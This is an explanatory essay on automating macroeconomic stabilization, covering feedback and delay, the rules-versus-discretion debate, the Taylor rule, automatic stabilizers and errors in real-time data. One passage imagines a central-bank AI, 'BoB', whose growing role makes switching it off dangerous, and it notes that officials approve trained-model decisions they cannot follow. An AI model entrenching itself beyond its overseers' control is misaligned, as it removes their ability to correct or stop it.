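# Risks of handing macroeconomic stabilization to autonomous algorithms

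## What a stabilization loop is and what handing one over means

Macroeconomic stabilization means keeping broad economic quantities, chiefly inflation, employment and the exchange rate, close to levels that a government or central bank has chosen. Committees of officials do most of this work, meeting every month or two to review statistics, debate, and adjust an interest rate. Some of it already happens with very little debate. A currency board buys and sells currency at prices it announced long before, and a stock exchange stops trading once an index has fallen by a preset percentage. Each of these is a stabilization loop, a repeated cycle of measuring a variable, comparing it with a target, and acting to bring it back. Handing over a loop means letting software decide the action.

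The idea of regulating an economy with engineers' methods is old. In 1949 A. W. H. Phillips, an electrical engineer turned economist, had a seven-foot machine of pipes and tanks running at the London School of Economics. Coloured water represented consumption, saving, taxes and trade, and an operator set policy by turning cranks. *Everything Is Under Control* (2009), Brian Hayes's essay in American Scientist, traces the idea from Phillips's machine to the early 1970s, when economists and control engineers held joint conferences and the Federal Reserve experimented with control theory. Enthusiasm faded after 1976, when the economist Robert Lucas objected that people change their behaviour once they know the policy.

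### The parts of a loop

A stabilization loop has a target, a measurement, a controller, an instrument, and an economy or market on which the instrument acts. The controller decides the action, and it can be a committee, a formula or a trained model. The instrument is what the controller can change.

| | US interest rate | Hong Kong currency peg | US trading halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 2% inflation and maximum employment | HK$7.75 to 7.85 per US dollar | No one-day fall of 7%, 13% or 20% |
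| Measurement | Price index for personal consumption expenditures, labour-market data | Market exchange rate | S&P 500 share index |
| Controller | A committee | A standing promise to buy and sell | An exchange rule |
| Instrument | Overnight interest rate | Quantity of Hong Kong dollars | Permission to trade |
| Acted on | Borrowers, employers, shoppers | Banks and currency holders | Traders |

The interest-rate loop has the longest path from instrument to target. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the US policy rate by choosing a target for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend each other reserves overnight. According to the Federal Reserve's public explainer *Monetary Policy*, the Fed steers this rate by changing the interest it pays on banks' balances at the Fed, since a bank has little reason to lend to anyone else for less. Short-term loan rates follow quickly,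 and mortgage rates, share prices and the exchange rate also move. Households and firms then change their spending, and employment and inflation respond only after that.

The Fed's policy committee, the FOMC, targets 2 percent inflation but sets no fixed goal for employment, because the level an economy can sustain depends mostly on things outside monetary policy and may not be directly measurable. CORE Econ's *Unit 5 Macroeconomic policy* explains that under inflation targeting, the government normally chooses the target inflation rate and the central bank is responsible for hitting it.

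Hong Kong's peg is much more mechanical. When the currency weakens to 7.85 per US dollar, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) buys Hong Kong dollars from any bank that asks. HKMA's *How Does the LERS Work?* explains that these purchases shrink the Aggregate Balance, a component of the monetary base, which makes Hong Kong dollars scarcer and raises local interest rates. Higher rates make the currency more attractive to hold, and the exchange rate moves back inside its band. At 7.75 the HKMA sells Hong Kong dollars, and the process works in reverse. HKMA's *On the operation of the Linked Exchange Rate System* (2023) reported that the weak side was triggered several times in early 2023 and the Aggregate Balance fell, which is how the mechanism normally works. People staff this loop but have hardly anything to decide, so a loop can be automatic in substance without clever software.

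A trading halt is an unusual stabilization loop because it only interrupts trading, without a target price or a push in any particular direction. Bookmap's *Trading circuit breakers and halts* gives the US thresholds for 2026: falls of 7 and 13 percent in the S&P 500 each pause trading for 15 minutes if they come before 3:25 p.m., and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. The official investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers* describes a separate mechanism for single shares, which sets a price band around each share's average over the preceding five minutes and pauses trading in the share if its price stays at the band's edge for 15 seconds.

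### Feedback and delay

A stabilization loop is negative feedback deliberately added to an economy that already contains both negative and positive feedback. Feedback is negative when the response opposes the original change, and positive when it adds to it. Despite the name, negative feedback is usually the welcome kind in economics. If demand for a good exceeds supply, its price rises, buyers hold back, and the price eases again. An inflationary spiral is positive feedback, because rising prices bring demands for higher wages, which raise prices further. The crash of 1987 was another example. According to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, falling prices frightened traders into selling, which lowered prices further. The New York Stock Exchange proposed trading halts after the crash.

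It might seem that a controller which always pushes against the gap must at least do no harm. This is false if its data are late, and a little arithmetic is enough to show it. Let x be the gap between a variable and its target, say inflation one point too high, and let k be the strength of the controller's push for each point of gap it sees. With up-to-date figures, the next gap is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t).

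With figures one period old, the controller responds to the previous gap instead:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1).

Suppose the gap has stood at 1 for two periods when the controller starts work.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late data, k = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Late data, k = 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 |
| Current data, k = 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

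The gentle controller closes the gap slowly. The forceful one overshoots slightly in period 3, to −0.2, which would be harmless if its data were current. But its latest figure still shows a gap of 1, so it pushes down by another 1.2 and the gap becomes −1.4. Each push is correct for the data available, but the swings still grow by roughly a tenth each period, and the next peaks after 1.91 are −2.55 and 3.33. With the same strength and current data, the gap is practically gone by period 5.

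In general, the loop with late data settles only if k is between 0 and 1, while the loop with current data settles if k is between 0 and 2. At exactly 1, the late-data loop repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. Delay therefore narrows the range of safe responses, and a strong response that works well with current data can keep the loop from settling when the data are late.

The second equation also describes a controller whose data are up to date but whose pushes take one period to arrive. Monetary policy has delays in both its data and its effects. Statistics on jobs and spending come out monthly or quarterly, and the San Francisco Fed's *How does monetary policy affect the U.S. economy?* puts the main effects of a policy move on output at three months to two years, and those on inflation at perhaps one to three years or more. Software could plausibly shorten the first delay but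 can do little about the second, which is largely the time households and firms take to respond.

A controller can remedy this by responding more gently, by reacting to how fast the gap is changing as well as to its size, or by keeping account of pushes whose effects have not yet appeared. In the example, the last remedy solves the problem completely, because a controller with the equation and a record of its previous push could calculate the present gap exactly, provided no new shock had arrived. But nobody knows an actual economy's equation that well. Engineers routinely calculate how close a system is to instability, but a 2009 American Scientist article reported that, as far as its author knew, nobody routinely did so for the monetary and fiscal policy of major economies.

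### Reflexivity

People's opinion of the controller affects the economy it is trying to stabilize. When holders of Hong Kong dollars change their opinion of the HKMA, for example, the exchange rate moves. The thermostat comparison used so far leaves this out, because a room loses heat at the same rate whether its thermostat is sound or about to break.

To a trader who trusts the peg, buying Hong Kong dollars at 7.84 looks like a good bet, because the currency can weaken by only one more cent before the HKMA must buy, but it can strengthen by nine. Private buyers therefore do much of the stabilizing before the HKMA acts. A trader who doubts the peg will sell at 7.85 while somebody still pays that price. Those sales shrink the Aggregate Balance and raise interest rates, which squeezes local borrowers and gives other holders a reason to wonder how long the HKMA will tolerate it. The rule and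 the instrument are the same in both cases, but unlike a thermostat's behaviour, the outcome depends on what people believe. Full US dollar backing of the monetary base makes this self-reinforcing selling much less likely in Hong Kong, but the HKMA still publicly answered rumours about the peg in *Revisiting the design and operation of the Linked Exchange Rate System* (2022), while insisting that the rumours did not affect the system's operation.

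This property is called reflexivity, meaning that beliefs about the controller change the variable it controls. The investor George Soros popularised the term in finance, though he uses it more broadly. Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, summarises his concept as a cognitive function (roughly, people trying to understand the world) and a manipulative function (roughly, people trying to change it), joined by a pair of feedback loops. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, grants that the point is common sense and complains that economists have gone to great lengths to ignore it.

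That complaint seems overdone, given that it closely resembles Lucas's objection of 1976. If borrowers and lenders can infer the rule by which the Fed sets rates, they will act in anticipation of it, and a model estimated on their old behaviour will be misleading. It is less settled how much this matters in practice. American Scientist gives two replies on behalf of control theory. First, circularity between a controller and what it controls is normal in any feedback system and need not prevent the system from settling down. Second, when the economist Ray Fair tested a model of the US economy in which people looked ahead to future policy, the results suggested that such behaviour was not common. Work by Glenn Rudebusch at the San Francisco Fed suggested the same.

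Reflexivity is probably stronger when people have more to gain from outguessing the central bank. A household choosing a mortgage gains little from doing so, while a fund with a large position against a currency peg may earn a fortune. Brunnermeier (2026) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that monetary policy is mostly a game of common interest between the central bank and markets, but can turn adversarial, especially when the bank commits its balance sheet to defending a price.

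### Scoring the outcome

To compare controllers, or to have a computer search for a good one, somebody has to define a bad outcome. Economists usually do this with a loss function, a formula that scores outcomes:

L = (π − π*)² + λ·y²

Here π is inflation, π* is its target, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain. The loss is zero only when both inflation and output are on target, which the lecture notes *Chapter 3 Policy* call the central bank's "bliss point". Because the misses are squared, a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss, and misses above and below target count equally.

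The weight λ determines how much lost output counts relative to excess inflation. Suppose the target is 2 percent and a central bank must choose between inflation of 3 percent with output 2 percent too low, and inflation of 4 percent with output where it should be. The first option has a loss of 1 + 4λ and the second has a loss of 4. The first, with its lost jobs, therefore has the lower loss if λ is below 0.75, and the second does if λ is above it. A committee can leave λ unstated and its members can disagree about it for years, but a program that minimizes this loss needs a value for λ before it starts.

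### Controller type and authority

Discussions of AI in central banking tend to conflate what kind of system the controller is with how much it may do before a person can stop it.

Controllers come in roughly four types. A fixed formula has coefficients that a person chose. An optimized formula has coefficients that a computer found by minimizing a loss function on a model of the economy. A trained model, such as a neural network built with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), turns data into actions through parameters that nobody set by hand. An LLM agent is a large language model that follows instructions in ordinary language and has tools and the authority to act.

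A controller's authority has its own scale, with four levels. At the first, the controller advises and people act. At the second, it acts unless somebody vetoes the action in time. At the third, it acts at once, and people keep only an emergency override, the power to stop, alter or reverse what it does. At the fourth, nobody can change it. Brunnermeier also separates authority from the type of system when he says that "AI agent" describes a role. The term covers both language-model systems and reward-maximizing traders, as long as they act with delegated authority.

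The Taylor rule is a fixed formula that calculates a policy interest rate from inflation and the output gap, and it serves only as advice. A stablecoin contract, a program meant to hold a digital token at a constant price, is often just as simple, but it sits at or near the top of the authority scale because it executes by itself and, depending on how it was written, either nobody can alter it or token holders can by vote. Terra, whose stablecoin collapsed in 2022, used a simple mechanism of this kind. Trading algorithms range from fixed formulas to trained models, and most act immediately, subject to an emergency override that may be the firm's own off switch or an exchange's halt. Unlike the other two, they are designed to make a profit and have no duty to stabilize anything, so from the exchange's point of view they are part of the market it acts on, as they were in the flash crash of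 2010.

A crude formula that nobody can stop may therefore be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only gives advice. Automation is also distinct from the economists' contrast between a rule, which commits the controller in advance to an action for each measured state, and discretion, which means choosing afresh each time. A committee can bind itself to a rule, although Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, thinks even half-promises about future rates are a mistake because they "inhibit our own freedom to make the right calls" (Warsh, 2026, *In Our Time*). An LLM agent with broad instructions would exercise something very like discretion.

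Central banks now use AI for analysis, but people still set interest rates. The European Central Bank uses AI in inflation forecasting (Mustacchi, *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, 2026), and central banks also use it in statistics, supervision and payment oversight (BIS, *Data science in central banking*, 2026).

Formal authority can still be a poor guide to actual influence. A system that selects which risks and scenarios a committee sees has already shaped the decision, so Mustacchi finds the distinction between supporting and making decisions less reassuring than it looks. The type of algorithm also matters. A person can check a two-term formula on paper, but an official who cannot follow a trained model's decision approves it blindly, because, as Brunnermeier points out, approving an action presupposes understanding it.

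An algorithm's influence may also grow without anyone deciding that it should. VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* imagines a Bank of England Bot, "BoB", that begins with low-level tasks and earns trust by doing them cheaply and well. The bank relies on it more each year and has less reason to maintain alternatives for a crisis. When BoB does something unacceptable, officials may still have the right to switch it off, but doing so could endanger the critical systems that depend on it.

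## The argument for binding policy to a rule

Economists argued for taking discretion away from central bankers long before software could replace them. Their case combines two objections, and an algorithm that addresses one does not necessarily address the other. From the 1930s, economists at the University of Chicago argued that officials had too much power given their limited knowledge and poor incentives. In 1977, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that even officials who understand the economy perfectly and want exactly what the public wants will get worse results with discretion than under a binding rule.

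### Simons and Friedman

Henry Simons of Chicago set the terms of the debate in his 1936 essay *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy*. As Tavlas (2020) explains, the Chicago economists wanted a rule to constrain the authorities and so reduce uncertainty about monetary policy. Irving Fisher of Yale also wanted stable prices, but would have left the authorities much discretion over how to achieve them.

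Milton Friedman, a former student of Simons who became the best-known advocate of monetary rules, noted that Simons wavered between fixing the quantity of money and telling the authorities to hold a price index steady. These rules give a controller very different tasks. A central bank can more or less set the quantity of money but can only influence a price index, so an order to stabilize prices doesn't specify what the bank should do day to day. In *A Program for Monetary Stability*, Friedman (1965) rejected the price-index rule for this reason. He proposed instead that the money stock should grow by a third of one percent every month, about 4 percent a year, regardless of economic conditions.

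Friedman's main example was the Great Depression. The US money stock fell by a third between 1929 and 1933, and he argued that the Federal Reserve had ample power to prevent it. George Harrison, who ran the New York Fed, pleaded for bond purchases that would get cash to failing banks, but a twelve-member committee repeatedly voted him down. After Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, the Fed raised its lending rates sharply, and about a tenth of US banks failed within six months. Friedman thought that the ablest and most public-spirited people might have made the same mistakes. He objected to a system that gave a few people the power to make such large ones.

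Friedman (1984), in *Monetary Policy Structures*, later told members of Congress that if the Fed had kept money growing at 3 percent a year, it would have become a "modest accounting agency" and "you might as well replace it with a computer." He had concluded that the Fed ignored his advice because its officials would have lost their importance by following it. *Mac or PC?* (Mankiw, 2007) reprints part of one of his last interviews, in which he still favoured the computer, with money growth of 3 to 5 percent. He said a wise and talented manager would sometimes beat it, but rarely. He added that it "depends very much on how the computer is programmed."

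Friedman's record supports that last remark. In the 1984 talk, he used past money growth to forecast inflation of 6 to 8 percent by the end of the year, but consumer prices rose by about 4 percent. He had adjusted his figures for new interest-paying bank accounts, which had changed how much money people wanted to hold. If an expert's forecast was that far off even with the adjustment, a program that made no adjustment could plausibly have done real damage.

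By then Friedman's ideal was even simpler. He wanted to freeze the monetary base (currency plus banks' deposits at the Fed) by constitutional amendment, and abolish the Fed. But in the early 1930s the base grew by about a fifth while the money stock fell by a third, largely because frightened depositors turned their deposits into cash. A frozen base would not have prevented the collapse he blamed on discretion, and would probably have made it worse. Friedman pointed out that federal deposit insurance has made such runs much less likely since 1934, but then much of the credit for preventing another collapse belongs to the insurance rather than the rule.

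Walter Heller, formerly President Kennedy's chief economic adviser, made the general objection to binding policy to a rule in a debate with Milton Friedman: "let's not lock the steering gear into place" (quoted in Hetzel, *Contributions of Milton Friedman to Economics*).

### Time inconsistency

Until 1977, defenders of discretion could answer any proposed rule with the seemingly decisive argument that a committee with a free hand can choose any good policy itself, so a rule can only take options away. Fischer (1988) describes this apparent dominance of discretion as the weakness in the general case for rules until then.

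*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the case for binding policy with the example of a flood plain. Suppose it is best for society that nobody builds there, but that if houses do go up, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. A government that sincerely announces "no dams" will still build them once the houses exist, and people who foresee this will build the houses. A law against building houses there prevents this, because the government never reaches the point where building dams looks sensible.

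Time inconsistency is a situation in which the plan that is best to announce is no longer best to carry out once people have believed it. It does not require a weak or dishonest government. Kydland and Prescott write that policymakers should lose their discretion, but not because they are "stupid or evil", and Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even when all households are identical.

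In the monetary version, people agree on wages and loans in advance, expecting a certain rate of inflation. If inflation turns out higher, real wages fall, and firms hire and produce more. Barro and Gordon (1983) argue in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that even a central bank acting only in the public's interest might want this, because taxes and unemployment benefits may hold work and output below the level that would be best for everyone. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. They calculate that, with about $1 trillion of US public debt outstanding in 1981, each extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

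A small model is enough to show the result. Let the central bank's loss be

L = π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)².

Here π is inflation, with a target of zero for simplicity, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts. The surprise, π − πᵉ, is also the output gap, assuming each point of surprise raises output by one percent. The central bank wants output k percent above its sustainable level, and λ is the weight on output, as before.

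Under discretion the central bank chooses π after people have formed their expectations, so it takes πᵉ as given. Setting the derivative of L with respect to π to zero gives

π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, or π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ).

Take λ = 0.5 and k = 2. If people expect zero inflation, the central bank's best choice is 0.67 percent. But people can work this out too. If they expect 0.67, its best choice is 0.89, and if they expect 0.89, it is 0.96. The process stops only where expected and actual inflation are equal. Putting πᵉ = π into the condition gives

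π = λk,

which is 1 percent here. This excess is the inflation bias. Output is no higher than it would have been with zero inflation, because nobody is surprised.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of zero, kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Promise of zero, broken once | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Discretion | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

If the central bank keeps its promise, the loss is one point lower than under discretion. But when the time comes to act, breaking the promise looks even better. Everybody can see this, so nobody believes the promise unless something prevents the central bank from breaking it.

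Kydland and Prescott drew from this a conclusion important for automation, that economic policy should not be planned with optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing the best action at each moment given the current state of a system. They tried the method on a model economy in which the government varied a tax credit for investment. In one case the resulting policy did worse than leaving the credit alone, by a margin equivalent to the variables being about 10 percent away from their targets on average. In another, firms changed their behaviour after each revision of the policy, the government revised it again, and the swings grew with every round. They acknowledged that their models were far from a tested theory of the business cycle, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

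A computer that recalculates the best interest rate every month is exercising discretion in the economists' sense, however mechanical it looks. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, Barro and Gordon (1981) define discretion as the kind of rule that gives no guarantees about the government's future behaviour, and a re-optimizing program fits that definition. The inflation bias would be the same if a flawless optimizer replaced the committee and minimized the same loss function, L. An optimized formula counts as a rule only if the central bank computes it once and then leaves it alone.

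### The Taylor rule

Friedman's rule ignores the state of the economy, but a rule does not have to. In 1993 the Stanford economist John Taylor published a formula that responds to both inflation and output:

i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2.

Here i is the policy interest rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the output gap. The first 2 is the inflation target, and the last 2 is Taylor's assumption about the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. With inflation at 2 percent and no output gap, the formula gives 4 percent. With inflation at 3 percent and output 1 percent above potential, it gives 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 6 percent. The rule tracked the Fed's actual rate closely from 1987 to 1992, although Taylor had not estimated it from the Fed's decisions in those years.

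Inflation appears twice in the formula, so each extra point of inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. This more than one-for-one response is the formula's most important feature. Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is roughly the interest rate minus inflation. If inflation rises by a point and the central bank raises its rate by only 0.8 points, the real rate falls by 0.2 points. Borrowing becomes cheaper, and the extra spending pushes inflation up further, creating positive feedback despite the rate increase. The requirement to raise the rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation is known as the Taylor principle.

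Suppose that inflation starts one point above target and falls by half a point the next year for each point the real rate is above neutral. If the rule raises the nominal rate by 1.5 points for each point of excess inflation, the excess shrinks by a quarter every year, leaving 0.24 points after five years. If the rule raises the rate by only 0.8 points, the excess grows by a tenth every year and reaches 1.6 points over the same period.

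The rule also contains no k. It targets output at its sustainable level, so a central bank that followed it would no longer try to push output higher, which is what causes the inflation bias. Taylor thought it practically impossible for policymakers to follow any particular formula mechanically, and he did not propose handing his to a machine, but he still wanted to preserve the idea of a rule.

### Has rule-like policy done better?

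The classic comparison is between US policy before and after Paul Volcker became Fed chairman in 1979. In *Monetary Policy Rules and Macroeconomic Stability* (2000), Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler used quarterly data from 1960 to 1996 to estimate how far the Fed moved its rate for each extra point of expected inflation. They estimated 0.83 points before Volcker, which violates the Taylor principle, and 2.15 points from 1979 on. Inflation climbed during the earlier period, and in the later one the Fed brought it down and kept it fairly low.

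Alex Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, David Papell and Ruxandra Prodan tested the Taylor rule more directly in *Deviations from Rules-Based Policy and Their Effects* (2014). For each quarter from 1965 to 2013, they measured the distance between the Fed's actual rate and the rate the rule prescribed, using the data officials had at the time. They then used statistical tests for breaks in the series to divide it into eras. The Fed stayed close to the rule until about 1974 and again from about 1985 to 2000, and strayed far from it in between and afterwards. By their loss functions, the economy generally did better in the eras close to the rule.

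This is decent evidence that rule-like policy and good outcomes go together, but much weaker evidence that one causes the other. The bad eras include the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008. A severe shock both damages the economy and gives officials a reason to depart from any formula, so the departures may partly be a result of bad conditions. After 2008, versions of the rule also called for rates well below zero, which the Fed could not easily deliver. In *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (2002), James Stock and Mark Watson estimated that better policy accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the drop in US economic volatility after the mid-1980s, and various kinds of luck for most of the rest.

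Supporters of rules also disagree about which rule produced the good years. Hetzel (2026), in *Reforming the Federal Reserve*, credits a "first-difference" rule, by which the Fed changed its rate in response to persistent changes in how fully the economy was using its workers and factories, and raised it before inflation appeared. Hetzel argues that a Fed following a Taylor rule in levels, like the one above, lets inflation emerge and then has to bring it back down. If both rules can be credited with the same fifteen years, a programmer cannot use those years to choose between them.

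A more basic problem with using this record to support automation is that no law or machine bound the FOMC in the 1990s. Its members debated and voted on policy, and they could depart from any formula whenever they liked. The years that best support the case for rules are therefore years in which a committee with full discretion happened to behave consistently.

### From a rule to a machine

The proposal to automate the central bank has come back with modern AI. In November 2026 the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of the former Fed chairman Alan Greenspan, called in the New York Times for an algorithmic Fed named "Milton". Fitzgerald (2026) welcomed the essay in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve* as support for a cause he had pushed since 2009. An older proposal came from the market monetarists, economists who want central banks to target total spending in the economy.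 Keyes describes it in *The case for replacing Mervyn King with a robot*. Investors would trade futures contracts on total spending, and a computer would do whatever moved the futures price to the target.

Put as carefully as possible, the argument for such a machine runs as follows.

Premise 1: Discretion is biased. Officials who are free to choose will produce too much inflation, with nothing to show for it.

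The argument's second premise is that a central bank can remove the inflation bias by binding itself to a rule. If people believe the commitment, inflation falls without any loss of output.

Premise 3: Software commits more firmly than people.

Conclusion: A central bank should let software set its interest rate by a rule.

**Discretion is biased.** If k is zero in the derivation, inflation under discretion is also zero, and there is no bias to correct. Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chairman in the mid-1990s, rejected the theory largely on this ground, saying that the central bankers he knew were not trying to push unemployment below its sustainable level.

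Even if the public does want k = 2, the government can appoint a central banker who cares less about output than the public does, as Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985. Suppose the public's λ is 0.5 and the central banker's is 0.1. Inflation under discretion is then 0.2 percent, and the public's loss is 0.04 + 2 = 2.04. The loss under a perfect commitment would be 2, so the appointment does almost as well without any rule. In a model with unexpected shocks, though, the same central banker would do too little to cushion output. Even so, independent central banks with published inflation targets work roughly like this, and they have become common since 1990.

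A central bank is only as independent as politicians will tolerate. The evidence from the present Fed is mixed. In *Central Banks in a Bind*, an October 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, the economist Adam Posen gave the Fed credit for raising its rate despite President Trump's loud opposition. But he also judged the Fed far behind on inflation and expected it to need three more increases by April.

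Friedman's complaint does not depend on k, since he was worried about errors. But his prime example was a collapse in prices, the opposite of what the inflation-bias model predicts, so it does not support this premise. It supports the looser claim that officials with discretion sometimes make serious mistakes. That is surely true, but it does not show whether a fixed formula would make fewer or less serious ones.

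**Commitment cures the bias.** This is correct within the model, but a formal commitment may not be necessary to get the benefit. Barro and Gordon showed that a central bank's reputation can partly substitute for one. In their example, a central bank that breaks its promise benefits from the surprise for one period, and in the next period people expect the inflation of the discretionary case. In the model above, breaking the promise lowers the loss by 0.67 (from 2 to 1.33) in the first period and raises it by 1 (from 2 to 3) in the next. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile as long as the central bank gives a loss next period more than two thirds of the weight it gives the same loss today.

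Barro and Gordon's result is less favourable. They assume that the benefit of surprise inflation is proportional to its size, so the gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation exactly equals the next period's penalty. Any discounting of the future makes the penalty too small, so reputation can support low inflation but not zero. Either way, reputation works best for patient institutions. Formal commitment is therefore worth most when an official is about to leave or a government faces an election it expects to lose.

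The model also has no shocks, so it understates the drawbacks of commitment. Kydland and Prescott themselves suggested arrangements that would make rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations", which amounts to an escape clause.

 

Software will reliably carry out a policy rule, raising the interest rate on schedule even a week before an election. But the inflation bias comes from the power to change course after people have formed their expectations, and whoever can edit the program still has that power. If the finance ministry can rewrite the formula overnight, a commitment written in code is only as credible as the ministry's own promise.

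Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay, so that changing a rule could not exploit the expectations people hold today. Friedman favored a constitutional amendment. Both approaches bind policy by making the rule slow and difficult to change, and a committee of people could operate under either one without an algorithm.

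Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be simple so that everybody could see when a policymaker deviated from them. Software that runs a published formula automatically goes further, because officials can no longer depart from the formula gradually through a series of plausible exceptions. They have to change the code or switch it off, and people will notice. Only short formulas have this advantage, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a trained model has followed the announced rule.

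The third premise is therefore true only of code that nobody can change quickly, which is also slow to correct when it is wrong. The case for an autonomous algorithm is strongest where politicians are impatient, the central bank has little reputation to lose, and the rule is simple enough to check. An independent central bank that already has a credible target can get most of the benefit in the model without one.

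### Automatic fiscal stabilizers

Governments already let one large stabilization mechanism run without anyone deciding when it should act. In a recession, tax receipts fall and spending on unemployment benefits rises, and both changes support household spending. Suppose a worker earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 in tax, then loses the job and receives $1,500 a month in benefits. Earnings fall by $4,000, but disposable income falls by only $1,500, from $3,000 to $1,500. The support ends automatically when the worker finds a new job.

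In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Friedman (1948) based an entire policy on this mechanism. Tax rates and benefit terms would stay fixed over the business cycle, and the government would create money to cover its deficits and retire money when it had a surplus. He later turned to money growth, a change Lothian and Tavlas (2016) attribute to his work with the economist Anna Schwartz, which persuaded him that money was the "primary mover" in the business cycle.

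Friedman argued that automatic action reduces delay. He divided the total lag into the time it takes to recognize a need, the time it takes to act, and the time it takes for the action to have an effect. Automatic stabilizers have no recognition lag, since losing a job triggers the benefit whether or not anyone has recognized a recession. Good administration can make the second lag very short. Friedman conceded that if the third lag were long and variable enough, even his automatic scheme could make fluctuations worse, though he thought discretionary measures would do so more often.

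Estimates of how much automatic stabilizers help depend on the outcome measured and the kind of shock. Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl simulated tax and benefit rules on household data in *Automatic Stabilizers and Economic Crisis* (2012). When all incomes fell by the same proportion, the rules absorbed 38 percent of the loss in the European Union and 32 percent in the United States. When the loss came through unemployment, they absorbed 47 and 34 percent. Alisdair McKay and Ricardo Reis modelled the whole economy in *The Role of Automatic Stabilizers in the U.S. Business Cycle* (2016) and found that the US stabilizers steadied total consumption but did little to steady output. The stabilizers mattered more when interest rates were stuck at zero.

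Several features make this kind of automation safe. The inputs are recorded facts about particular people, such as a lost job or a smaller pay packet, so the system needs no forecast and no estimate of the output gap. The law caps what each household can receive, and an error in one case does not affect others. People can cheat on benefits, but traders cannot profit by betting that the unemployment office will abandon its rule. Workers who count on the benefit also have less reason to cut spending when they hear rumours of layoffs.

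People also keep control of the design. Under Friedman's plan, officials would choose, perhaps every five or ten years, the income level at which the budget should balance. Legislatures today can change tax rates and benefit terms by passing a law. An automated interest rate would lack most of these protections. A single rate would affect every borrower at once and depend on quantities that nobody can observe directly, and investors would stand to gain or lose large sums on its next change.

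## What a fixed rule cannot measure or foresee

The Taylor rule calculates an interest rate from four numbers: inflation, the inflation target, the output gap and the neutral rate. Officials choose the target, and statisticians measure inflation reasonably well, although they later revise their figures. But economists can only infer the output gap and the neutral rate from models, and they often change their estimates years afterwards. Even software that applies the formula perfectly will pass every error in these numbers into the interest rate.

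### Data that are wrong when they are needed

With Taylor's own constants, the formula simplifies to

i = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y.

Suppose inflation is 3 percent and output is 1 percent above what the economy can sustain. The rule sets the interest rate at 1 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 6 percent. But if the first estimates put output 2 percent below the sustainable level, the rule sets the rate at 1 + 4.5 − 1 = 4.5 percent. The real interest rate is then about 1.5 percent, which is below Taylor's neutral rate of 2 percent, so the central bank stimulates an economy that is already overheating. No test of the software would reveal a fault, because the calculation is correct.

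Errors of this kind are common. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (1997), Athanasios Orphanides used the estimates Federal Reserve staff had at the time to recalculate the Taylor rule for 1987 to 1992, the years in which it closely matches the Fed's decisions. Revisions to those estimates within a single year changed the prescribed rate by more, on average, than the Fed changed its actual rate from one quarter to the next.

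Taylor had argued, using revised data, that the Fed kept its interest rate well below what his rule prescribed in the 1970s, which suggests that the rule would have prevented the decade's high inflation. Orphanides (2002), in *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation*, repeated the comparison for each quarter from late 1968 to 1979, using only the data published by that quarter. With that data, the rule's prescriptions were surprisingly close to what the Fed did, including its rate cuts in the recessions of 1970 and 1974.

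Most of the difference came from the output gap. Official estimates at the time made the economy look weaker than later data did, by about two percentage points in 1969 and more than ten by 1975. Since the rule puts a weight of one half on the gap, this lowered the prescribed rate by about one point in 1969 and more than five by 1975. Early figures also understated inflation by over a point in the two years before it surged in 1974, which lowered the prescribed rate by another point and a half.

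Officials had good reasons for their mistake. The economy had grown by 4.2 percent a year from 1950 to 1969, and in 1970 they assumed that potential output would keep growing by 4.3 percent a year. Actual growth from 1970 to 1998 averaged 2.8 percent. They also thought the economy could sustain 4 percent unemployment, but later estimates of the sustainable rate were about 6 percent or higher. The first estimate for spring 1975 was that output was about 15 percent below potential. The 1977 revision reduced this gap to 10 percent, and by 1979 the estimate was closer to 8 percent.

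A lasting error in the gap produces lasting inflation, even if the central bank obeys the Taylor principle. For inflation to be steady, the real interest rate has to equal the neutral rate, so the rule's other two terms must cancel:

0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y = 0, or π = 2 − y,

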